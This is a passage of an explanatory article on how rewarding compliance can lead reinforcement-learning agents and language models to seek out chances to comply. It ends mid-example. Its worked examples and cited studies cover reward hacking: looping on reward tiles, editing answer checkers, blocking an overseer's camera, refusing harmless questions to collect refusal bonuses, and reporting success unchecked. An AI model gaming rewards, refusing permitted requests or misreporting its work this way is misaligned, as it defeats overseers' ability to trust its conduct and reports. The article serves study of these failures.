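# When rewarding compliance gives agents a reason to seek out chances to comply

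## What does it mean to seek out chances to comply?

Developers train many AI systems by reward. A person or a program scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Part of the score often rewards good conduct rather than finished work, such as refusing a dangerous request, checking a calculation, asking permission before deleting a file, or stopping when told to. The system can collect such a reward only when the occasion arises, since it cannot refuse a request that nobody has made. If its own behaviour affects how often the occasion arises, it can earn more reward by making the occasion more common, without behaving any better.

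The usual illustration is a cleaning robot that makes a mess to earn the reward for cleaning it up. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) considered a vacuuming agent judged by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up and score well. They explained that the designer cares about how clean the floor is but uses this measure because weighing the dirt is easier. In a later edition, the example is in the main text, and the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and starts over. That edition recommends giving a point for each clean square of floor at each moment instead, and more generally rewarding what designers want in the environment rather than the behaviour they expect to produce it. *Concrete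 Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a well-known list of research problems, mentions in one sentence that a robot rewarded for cleaning messes "may intentionally create work".

These are thought experiments, and neither the textbook nor the 2016 paper reports a robot that did this. The textbook's advice is also easier to follow for a clean floor than for a rule such as "ask before you delete". A clean floor is a state of the world that a designer can reward directly. For the rule, the state to reward would be something like "no file is missing that its owner wanted", which is hard to measure, so the designer rewards the asking instead.

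### Agents, rewards and returns

The robot is an agent, which Russell and Norvig define as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions: for each situation, or state, the policy gives an action or a probability for each possible action. After an action the agent receives a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one run of the task, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, sets how much less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of how these ideas carry over to language models, define the return from step t as

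Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to increase its expected return.

A robot runs for ten steps with γ = 1 in a room of two squares, both clean at the start. If the designer gives one point for each act of cleaning, the robot earns nothing by leaving the floor alone and 5 points by alternately dumping dirt on one square and sucking it up. If the designer instead gives one point per clean square per step, the robot earns 20 points by leaving the floor alone and 15 by dumping and cleaning.

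A compliance bonus is a reward for doing what a rule requires, such as refusing, checking, confirming or stopping. A trigger is a situation where the rule applies, so the agent can earn the bonus. Some triggers come from outside, as when a stranger asks a chatbot for help with a poison. Others are agent-caused, meaning that the agent's own earlier actions created or prolonged them.

The incentive comes from the way a return adds up. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the fact that a policy's expected return is the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, all summed. For a compliance bonus of size b this gives

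expected bonus = b × (number of triggers) × (share of triggers in which the agent complies),

with the triggers discounted for delay if γ is below 1. A designer who adds the bonus has the last factor in mind, but the middle factor pays just as well. With a bonus of 1, ten triggers and 60% compliance, the agent collects 6. Perfect compliance would bring 10. Twenty triggers at the old 60% would bring 12. And once an agent complies every time, the number of triggers is the only thing left to raise. Whether raising it is worth the trouble depends on what a trigger costs the agent in other rewards and in time.

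### How developers train language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Yang and colleagues treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and one complete response as an episode. The model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then to imitate good example answers, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. In training on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. An AI judge can replace the human raters, and in mathematics or programming an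 automatic check can supply the reward, such as whether the code passes its tests. A widely used method called GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Comparing answers to the same prompt limits what a model can gain from triggers, but only in short exchanges. If the prompt itself contains the trigger, every answer in the group faces it, so no answer can score higher by having caused it. In a long task, where the model runs commands and reads the results, many triggers depend on its own earlier steps. Suppose four attempts at a task all succeed, each request for confirmation earns one point, and three attempts ask once while the fourth asks twice. The average bonus is 1.25, so training makes the fourth attempt more likely and the other three less likely. Delaying the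 bonus does little to reduce this gain. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all training of language models sets the discount factor γ to 1, which means that a late bonus counts as much as an early one.

### Four ways to earn more without behaving better

The most direct way to seek out chances to comply is to cause the situations that call for compliance. A child who gets a sweet for every apology can earn more sweets by stepping on more toes. Each apology may be proper, but the parents would still prefer that the child step on fewer toes.

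An agent can also prolong a trigger that it did not start. A guard who is paid extra for every hour spent beside a broken door has a reason not to report it. Similarly, an AI system that earns reward at each step for holding back while a warning is active has a reason to leave the warning active when it could clear it.

An agent can get more chances to comply by splitting one task into several. For example, an office worker who earns credit for each purchase sent to a manager for approval can order ten boxes of paper on ten forms, each a proper request, when one form would have been enough.

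Relabelling means treating a situation as a trigger when it is not one. A lifeguard who is paid a bonus for each rescue can pull out swimmers who were only floating. Similarly, a language model can refuse a harmless question as though it were harmful.

Relabelling earns reward only if the grader, the person or program that hands out the reward, makes the same mistake as the agent or pretends along with it, and counts the floating swimmer as a drowning one. Causing, prolonging and splitting earn reward even from a grader that sees everything and judges each event correctly, because the mess was real and the robot did clean it. More accurate grading therefore helps against relabelling but does little about a robot that tips out its own dustbag, unless the grader also checks where the dirt came from.

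An agent can cause triggers without seeking them out. A robot that moves the sofa to clean behind it stirs up dust, and a programming agent that takes on harder jobs will run into more actions that need permission. The test is whether the agent causes more triggers than it would have without the bonus, which a raw count doesn't show.

Language models have shown at least the simplest form of this pattern, returning repeatedly to an event that gives reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several models in Boat Race, a small grid with a circular track and arrow tiles that give reward. The intended task is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell into a loop of stepping onto one arrow tile, collecting the reward and stepping straight back. It averaged 12.66 on the hidden score for real progress, against 48.42 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking,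 which went round the track. The prompt didn't tell either model the goal, and the tiles reward progress rather than obedience to a rule, so the result is at best an analogue of trigger-seeking.

### What it is not

Seeking out chances to comply for the sake of the reward is a form of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of that term: optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true objective leads to poor performance on the true objective. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic, so a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans both of the other rooms. They also proved that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, any two reward functions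 are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Almost any compliance bonus is therefore exploitable in principle, though the theorem does not show that training will find the exploit.

Within that family, seeking triggers is easy to confuse with deceiving the checker. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes, so it closes its eyes or covers the mess with something it can't see through. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that minimises visible clutter by pushing things under tables. Neither robot does the cleaning, whereas the robot that dumps and re-cleans does all the cleaning it is rewarded for. A better camera would reveal the clutter under the table, but footage of the dumping robot would confirm that it earned every point.

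Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), separate reward gaming, where the agent exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. An agent that causes a trigger so that it can be rewarded for complying is gaming the reward, since the scoring process works as designed. This behavior fits awkwardly into the scheme of Wang and colleagues, whose category for exploits of the environment covers rewritten tests and doctored logs, because the robot changes its environment without interfering with how it is scored. These distinctions affect how to read published figures. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling different mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate, and a rate for cheating on software tests does not estimate how often models create chances to comply.

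Sincere over-caution looks the same as relabelling from outside, but only relabelling depends on a bonus for refusing. A sincerely over-cautious model may refuse a question about killing a stuck computer process because it has misread the word "kill", or because it learned by imitating examples that were too careful.

### No plan is necessary

Training can make an agent seek out chances to comply even if it never represents reward at all, although "seeking out" suggests a plan. Suppose that early in training the robot knocks over a bin by accident, clears up the spill and earns its bonus. The update makes the actions that preceded the high return more likely, including knocking over the bin. After enough repetitions, the robot learns to knock over bins. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes reward in this way: it strengthens whatever computations led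 up to it, and an agent need not come to value the reward itself. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected, with no need for a coherent long-term goal.

Turner's essay gives another reason for doubt. If reward only strengthens what the agent has already done, a robot that never spills anything in training never learns to spill. It may instead form habits of putting rubbish away, which would conflict with dumping it. Mathematical guarantees that an agent will find the highest-return policy assume far more exploration than real training allows. We can therefore calculate which behaviour would earn the most reward under a bonus, but we need an experiment to find out whether an agent learns it.

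Some models appear to track what their graders reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader over the other authority. This difference tended to grow across checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, because a model can hack through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward.

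The same method could show whether a model refuses because it believes refusals are rewarded. It would miss a model that refuses too much out of habit learned from the bonus, since changing that model's beliefs about the grader wouldn't change its behavior. To detect such a habit, a developer has to train the model twice, once with the bonus and once without, and compare how often each version refuses.

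## When does a compliance bonus make it worth causing the situation that pays it?

Before training an agent twice to look for the habit, a developer can work out on paper whether a bonus gives the agent any reason to cause triggers, using a model with two adjustable numbers. An episode lasts ten steps, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for an ordinary step. When a trigger occurs, the agent can comply and receive a bonus b, or violate the rule and receive 3 minus a penalty p. The 3 represents whatever makes the violation tempting, such as the time an agent saves by deleting files without asking. During an ordinary step, the agent can also give up 1 unit of reward to cause a trigger, which replaces the ordinary work at the next step.

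An agent that meets no triggers earns 10. If it causes one and complies, it earns 9 from ordinary steps, loses 1 and collects b, which makes 8 + b. Causing a trigger therefore earns the agent more when b is greater than 2. The penalty doesn't affect this threshold, because an agent that complies never incurs it.

Two quantities describe any choice of b and p. The gap, b − (3 − p), is how much more reward the agent gets from complying than from violating once it is in the trigger. The level, b − 1, is how much more reward it gets from entering the trigger and complying than from never entering. The three designs below have the same gap.

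| Design | Complying pays | Violating pays | Gap | Level | Gain from causing one trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only (b = 4, p = 0) | 4 | 3 | 1 | +3 | +2 |
| Penalty only (b = 0, p = 4) | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Balanced (b = 1, p = 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Complying beats not complying by the same margin under every design, so an agent's best action inside a trigger is always to comply. But the designs set different levels of reward inside the trigger, and the level determines whether the agent gains by being there. Under the bonus-only design, an agent can alternate between causing triggers and complying, and five triggers in ten steps give it a reward of 20, twice what it would get from honest work. Under the penalty-only design, a trigger lowers even a compliant agent's reward by 1, so the agent would give up as much as 1 in reward to avoid it, for instance by disabling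 the warning that starts it. The balanced design gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid triggers.

The designs differ only by a constant that applies when the trigger condition is met. Adding 3 to both payoffs of the balanced design produces the bonus-only design, and subtracting 1 from both produces the penalty-only design. A test that gives an agent a harmful request and records whether it refuses therefore measures the effect of the gap between the two payoffs, but cannot be used to determine their level.

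In this model, a bonus alone can't get the level right, because b must exceed 3 to beat the temptation, and any b above 2 already makes triggers worth causing. The designer also needs a penalty, so that b can set the level and p can then set the gap. A later section covers how well penalties work in practice.

Even the balanced design is neutral only when its assumptions hold. If the agent complies in 90% of triggers and fails to in the rest, it earns an average of 0.9 per trigger, slightly less than from ordinary work. If the designer raises the penalty to 13 for safety, the average falls to −0.1, and the agent would give up as much as 1.1 in reward to avoid a trigger. Ordinary work doesn't always earn 1 either. When an agent is stuck and its ordinary steps earn nothing, a bonus of 1 for asking permission becomes attractive, and the agent gains by prolonging any trigger it can prolong without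 losing reward.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

The bonus-only design leads an agent to cause triggers only if the agent's actions affect when triggers occur, training credits the later bonus to the earlier action, the bonus outweighs what the agent loses by causing the trigger, and the agent tries the behaviour at least occasionally during training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present when a behaviour would raise the learner's score, revealed when the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued when it actually does so. The agent's influence over triggers and the net gain from causing them determine whether the incentive is present, credit assignment largely determines whether training reveals it, and exploration affects whether the agent pursues it.

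If a random-number generator places two triggers in the episode, the agent has no influence over them and can't add a third. A compliant agent then earns 8 from ordinary steps and 8 from two bonuses of 4, but the larger bonus gives it no more reason to try to cause triggers than a bonus of 1 would.

Causal influence diagrams can show, without any numbers, whether an agent could have a reason to influence a variable. They have nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (here, the reward) and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable, apart from the decision's other effects, would change the agent's expected utility. They proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from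 the decision through the variable to the utility. In their example, a recommender system chooses posts, the posts shift a user's opinions, and the opinions affect clicks, which are the reward. The system can therefore gain by changing opinions. They propose rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, which breaks the chain.

An agent's earlier actions can lead to a compliance bonus by causing the situation that triggers it. Random timing prevents this because the agent's actions no longer affect when the trigger occurs. The designer wants the agent to earn the bonus through its conduct once the situation arises. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) makes the same distinction between wanted and unwanted paths to reward, for an agent that should collect diamonds but can also rewrite the rule that determines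 what earns reward.

The diagrams show which incentives the structure allows but, as Everitt and colleagues note, not how strong those incentives are. All three designs in the table have the same diagram, although one makes the agent seek triggers, another makes it avoid them, and the balanced one does neither. The definition of a control incentive also leaves out side effects, which is right for this purpose. For example, a robot that raises dust by moving a sofa has no control incentive on dust if dust doesn't affect its reward.

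Credit is easiest to remove through the discount factor γ. The agent spends 1 now and gains b − 1 one step later, so causing a trigger changes its return by

−1 + γ(b − 1).

With b = 4, this is positive when γ is above one third. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so nothing offsets the loss of 1.

Experiments support this part of the model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. They rewarded the tests for being correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the reward for the code back to the tests, taught the model to write easy tests and then poor code that passed them. When the researchers trained each step only on its own reward, with the same scoring, the model's code did better on held-out tests. In a small grid world,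 they rewarded an agent for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. An agent that optimised one step at a time, guided by an overseer's estimate of how useful each step was, pushed in one box as intended.

Neither task pays for obeying a rule, but in both, an early action earns little by itself and sets up a reward for a later one, as when an agent causes the situation that pays a compliance bonus. The protection also depends on where the overseer's estimate comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step of a loan application review task by letting a frozen model finish the episode and measuring the result, the manipulation came back.

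Setting γ to 0 doesn't always stop an agent from learning to give up reward now for more later. Krueger and colleagues built a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, much as causing a trigger lowers reward now and brings a bonus later. A simple learner with γ = 0 ignored the later gain. But agents often learned to cooperate when the researchers added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Even without the outer loop, Q-learning with γ = 0, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, kept cooperating on 80 to 90% of steps in three of five runs. The agent mostly repeated its last move, so cooperating tended to coincide with the good reward that its previous cooperation had brought. A developer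 who trains several short-sighted agents and keeps the one with the most compliance points is selecting much as the outer loop did, and may favor agents that cause triggers.

Under the bonus-only design, causing a trigger isn't worthwhile if it reduces the agent's reward by 4 instead of 1, because the agent then loses 1 overall each time. The loss is the same if the trigger displaces four ordinary steps instead of one. But many real tasks reward only the finished result, so an extra step doesn't reduce the agent's reward until the agent nears a time limit.

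Even when the incentive exists, training can't reinforce the behaviour unless the model sometimes tries it. Suppose a model causes an unnecessary trigger in one attempt out of a thousand. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same prompt, can reinforce this only if at least one attempt in the group does it. With 16 attempts, 98.4% of groups contain no example. With 64 attempts, 93.8% contain none, so about four times as many groups show the behaviour. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for answers that are right with probability p: a share pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ of groups of size G are all right or all wrong, and so provide no training signal.

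In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) let models either solve an arithmetic puzzle or edit the files that check the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on example solutions, about 1.2% of which involved cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in over 96% of cases, while Llama3.1-8B still hardly cheated. A bonus that looks harmless with one model may therefore not be harmless with another that has seen a few examples of the exploit.

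How often a model cheats at the start of training is a poor guide to how soon cheating becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes and noted when a model cheated in at least half of its attempts. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. Models reached it sooner when more attempts were sampled per prompt, as one would expect, since a rare behaviour is more likely to appear in a larger sample.

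### Constant rewards and the length of an episode

The level depends on the difference in reward between a trigger and an ordinary step, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. If the designer adds 5 to the reward at every step, ordinary work over ten steps earns 60, and causing one trigger under the bonus-only design earns 62, so the advantage is still 2. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states the general rule that, without discounting, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the return by c times the number of steps, which does not change the ranking of policies if every episode from a given state has the same length.

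The ranking of policies can change when the agent controls how long the episode lasts. In that paper's example, an agent loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If the designer shifts the reward to +1 per step, the best policy is never to reach the goal.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out when delay becomes profitable for an agent that earns a reward R each time it acts as an expert would. At the last step before the goal, the agent can finish and collect R. It can also do something else for no reward, make an expert move for R at the next step, and alternate in this way for ever. Delay is worth

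γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²),

which exceeds R once γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.9, delaying earns 4.7 times as much as finishing. In their experiments, agents with always-positive rewards failed to complete simple grid tasks. Agents with always-negative rewards completed the simple tasks even when the reward contained no information about the expert, merely because finishing stopped the losses. Where an episode could also end in failure, for example by stepping into lava, the same negative rewards led to poor policies.

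A trigger that lasts several steps behaves like a small episode of this kind. Suppose a warning is active when the agent starts work, the agent receives b for each step it holds back, and it can clear the warning after the first step without losing any reward. Under the bonus-only design with b = 4, it earns 40 by leaving the warning on for all ten steps and 13 by clearing it and going to work. If the agent loses nothing by prolonging a trigger, it gains from doing so whenever b exceeds 1, but it gains from causing a single-step trigger only when b exceeds 2. If the agent can prolong the triggers it causes, a smaller bonus is enough to make causing them worthwhile. With b = 1.5, the agent loses 1 by starting a false alarm and gains 0.5 for each step the alarm lasts, so it comes out ahead once the alarm has lasted three steps. An agent that starts one at the first step and holds back for the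 other nine earns 13.5, compared with 10 for ordinary work.

The designer may not have chosen the overall reward level. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* explains that when a reward model learns by comparing clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change its predictions about which clip people prefer, so the data cannot determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating the end of an episode as an endless series of steps with zero reward, which gives the learned rewards a fixed point of comparison.

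When raters compare two answers to the same dangerous request, they show how much better refusing, the compliant answer, is than helping. They don't show whether a dangerous request should earn more reward than an ordinary one. If a developer later uses a reward model trained on these comparisons to score the steps of a long task, the overall level of reward for dangerous requests will be whatever the model happened to learn.

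### Single answers and long tasks

An agent trained on single answers has little influence over whether the situation that pays the bonus arises. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this kind of training as a one-step decision problem, and the response has no effect on which prompt comes next.

The overall level of the rewards then cancels out, because GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting its group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Suppose a prompt contains a dangerous request, and three of four attempts comply with the rule while one violates it. The rewards are 4, 4, 4 and 3 under the bonus-only design, 0, 0, 0 and −1 under the penalty-only design, and 1, 1, 1 and 0 under the balanced design. Under all three, the compliant attempts score +0.58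 and the violation scores −1.73, so the model receives identical training. If all four attempts comply, every score is zero whatever the size of the bonus, as *BV-Blend* (2026) proves for any group with equal rewards.

The cancellation also happens outside GRPO. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) restates the standard result that subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the model's action leaves the expected update unchanged. The level is such a number as long as every answer to the prompt shares it. In the paper's experiments on science questions, models learned about as well when a constant replaced the group average.

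Relabelling breaks that condition, because only some of the answers earn the bonus. Suppose a good answer to a harmless question earns 1, a proper refusal earns a bonus b, and the grader mistakes an unnecessary refusal for a proper one with probability f. Refusing then earns f × b on average. With a bonus of 4, refusing beats answering once the grader errs more than a quarter of the time. With a bonus of 1, refusing can at best equal a good answer, but it may still beat a poor one, so unnecessary refusals would first become worthwhile on hard questions. In the extreme case, the bonus depends on the agent's own unchecked report. The formal model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) shows that such an agent does best to report success every time, for any positive bonus.

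A model can create its own triggers within a single long answer, for example by writing an error and then correcting it for credit. Long agent tasks give it far more opportunities to do this. Suppose four attempts begin from the same instructions, three earn 10 through ordinary work, and one causes a trigger and complies. Under the bonus-only design, that attempt earns 12 and scores +1.73, so training makes it more likely. Under the balanced design, it earns 9 and scores −1.73, so training makes it less likely.

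Dividing by the standard deviation makes a small bonus reinforce causing the trigger as strongly as a large one if the attempts differ in nothing else. A net gain of 0.1 then also scores +1.73. In practice, attempts differ for many reasons, which would remove much of a small gain's effect. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the reinforcement shrinks with the gain.

GRPO also supplies the credit that the incentive needs, because it applies an attempt's score equally to every token in that attempt (*Le Critique*, 2026). The command that caused the trigger receives as much reinforcement as the polite request for permission that followed. Long tasks trained with GRPO therefore provide both influence and credit by default. Whether a model learns to cause triggers then depends on how much reward it loses by causing one and on whether any attempt happens to do so.

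## What have reinforcement learning agents done when paid for progress or for obeying rules?

In the late 1990s Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, and it earned reward by riding in circles. Randløv (1998) describes the easier half of the problem, staying upright, in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing and the position of the handlebars, and it chose how hard to turn them and how far to shift its weight. For this part, its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. On average it fell about 500 times before it could keep its balance for 1,000 seconds.

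In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then gave the agent a goal to ride to. An agent that rides at random hardly ever reaches a distant goal, so they added a reward for driving towards it. This is an example of reward shaping, which means adding reward that guides learning but is not part of the task. In their first experiments they did not punish the agent for driving away from the goal, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this circling.

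Suppose the agent earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and about 60 metres further away during the other, so each lap earns about 60. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 once, while 17 laps earn about 1,020 and the agent can keep going. Riding away from the goal makes the next approach possible, just as dumping dirt makes the next round of cleaning possible. The bicycle agent had no rule to obey, but it is a real case of a trained agent undoing its own progress because doing so earned more reward.

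### Charging for lost progress

The obvious repair is to take back, when the bicycle rides away, whatever it earned by riding closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how to do this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual task reward plus

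F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over n steps, with each reward discounted for delay, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum depends only on the first and last potentials, not on the route between them.

For example, an agent might go from place A to B to C and back to A, where A, B and C have potentials 0, 2 and 5.

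| Move | Reward for progress only | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9, discounted to the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 |
| C to A | 0 | −5 | 0.81 × (−5) = −4.05 |
| Whole lap | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer left γ out of the formula and used the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the reward, an agent with γ = 0.9 would again gain from going around the loop. A lap would be worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × 5 = 0.65, because the loss of 5 comes last and is discounted most.

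It is easiest to see why this shaping leaves the best policy alone in a run that never ends. With γ below 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to nothing, and the extra rewards total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The formal proof, as Klassen sets it out, starts from Q*(s, a), the highest expected return an agent can get after taking action a in state s. This equals the expected value of the immediate reward R plus the discounted return from acting as well as possible afterwards:

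Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E stands for the expected value and max picks the best next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[(R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The inner bracket R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the shaped reward, R + F. The equation matches the one above it with Q* − Φ in place of Q*, so Q* − Φ is the best return in the shaped task. In any given state, it differs from Q* by Φ(s) for every action, so the best action stays the best. The same subtraction works for any policy, so shaping doesn't reorder poor policies either. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that an extra reward of any other form can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out.

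Runs that end need one more condition, because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) may depend on where the agent stops. Suppose γ = 1 and the starting potential is 0. The agent can finish the job for a reward of 10 in a state with potential 0, or give up halfway for a reward of 8 in a state with potential 5. With shaping, finishing earns 10 and giving up earns 13. The designer prevents this by setting the potential of every final state to 0, so that the last step cancels any shaping reward the agent has accumulated. When γ = 1, the proof also requires every policy to reach a final state eventually. A time limit creates final states too, since the run can end in whatever state the agent has reached. If the designer doesn't set the potential to 0 there as well, the agent is rewarded for being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

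The potential can depend only on information in the state. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent has to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rises with the number of flags collected, so the state has to include that number. If the designer instead gave a fixed reward for every visit to a flag, the agent could gain reward by revisiting flags, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles.

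### A bonus that cancels can't enforce a rule

The guarantee is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to obey a rule that reduces its reward. In the ten-step model above, violating the rule earns 3 before any penalty, and complying earns nothing before any bonus. Suppose the designer tries to make complying more rewarding by giving a potential of 4 to the state of having complied. The agent earns 4 as soon as it complies, but loses it again by the end of the episode, when the potential has to be back at 0. Over the whole episode, complying earns 0 and violating earns 3. An agent that maximises its return would therefore violate the rule, although one that looks only one step ahead would comply.

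Designers use potential-based shaping mainly to speed up learning. It can help an agent find a behaviour that its task reward already favours, but it cannot make obeying a rule the better choice when the task reward favours breaking it. Doing that requires a reward that doesn't cancel out, which can also let the agent gain by looping or delaying.

### Restraining bolts

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues proposed a reward that does not cancel. In *Star Wars*, owners fit a restraining bolt to a droid to limit what it does. Their version is a set of rules, each with a bonus added to the reward the agent already learns from. In one example, a robot earns reward for serving drinks and snacks at a party. The bolt requires it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to give no alcohol to minors. Only the bolt has information about the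 guests' ages.

The designer writes each rule in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events occur. Its state shows at every step whether the history so far satisfies the rule. The agent receives that state as an extra input, because otherwise it could not act differently at different stages of fulfilling the rule. On each step where the history satisfies the rule, the agent receives the bonus r. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that the best policy for the task and the automaton together is also the best policy for the rewards as the designer wrote them, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle such rules.

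The trouble comes with rules that have a condition. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account of this research for general readers, uses the rule that if pedestrians are at a crossing, nearby vehicles must stop. In logic, "if A then B" is false in only one case, when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the whole statement counts as true. A car on an empty road therefore satisfies the pedestrian rule at every moment, and earns the bonus at every moment, without having done anything for a pedestrian. For a rule that the agent can break and then resume keeping, and with no discounting, the total is

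total bonus = r × (number of steps − number of steps on which the agent breaks the rule).

This differs from a compliance bonus that the agent can earn only inside a trigger. The car earns r whether it stops for a pedestrian or drives on an empty road, so it gains nothing by causing a trigger. It can gain by making the episode longer, because the bonus accrues even if the episode contains no triggers. The bonus therefore works much like the constant added to every step's reward in the previous section.

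### The merchant who stays with the bandits

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, showed how badly this can go. Their agent is a travelling merchant that crosses a grid map from home to a market, gathering wood and ore along the way to sell. When bandits attack it in dangerous areas, it can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in their set-up.

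The paper's worked example uses a small map with one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. The merchant gets a reward of 50 for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it sells. The rule is that if the merchant is at a tree, it must not cut wood, and it gets a reward of r on every step where the rule holds. The merchant starts in the dangerous area. The example compares three policies.

If it obeys, it fights its way out, gathers the ore and sells it, for a return of

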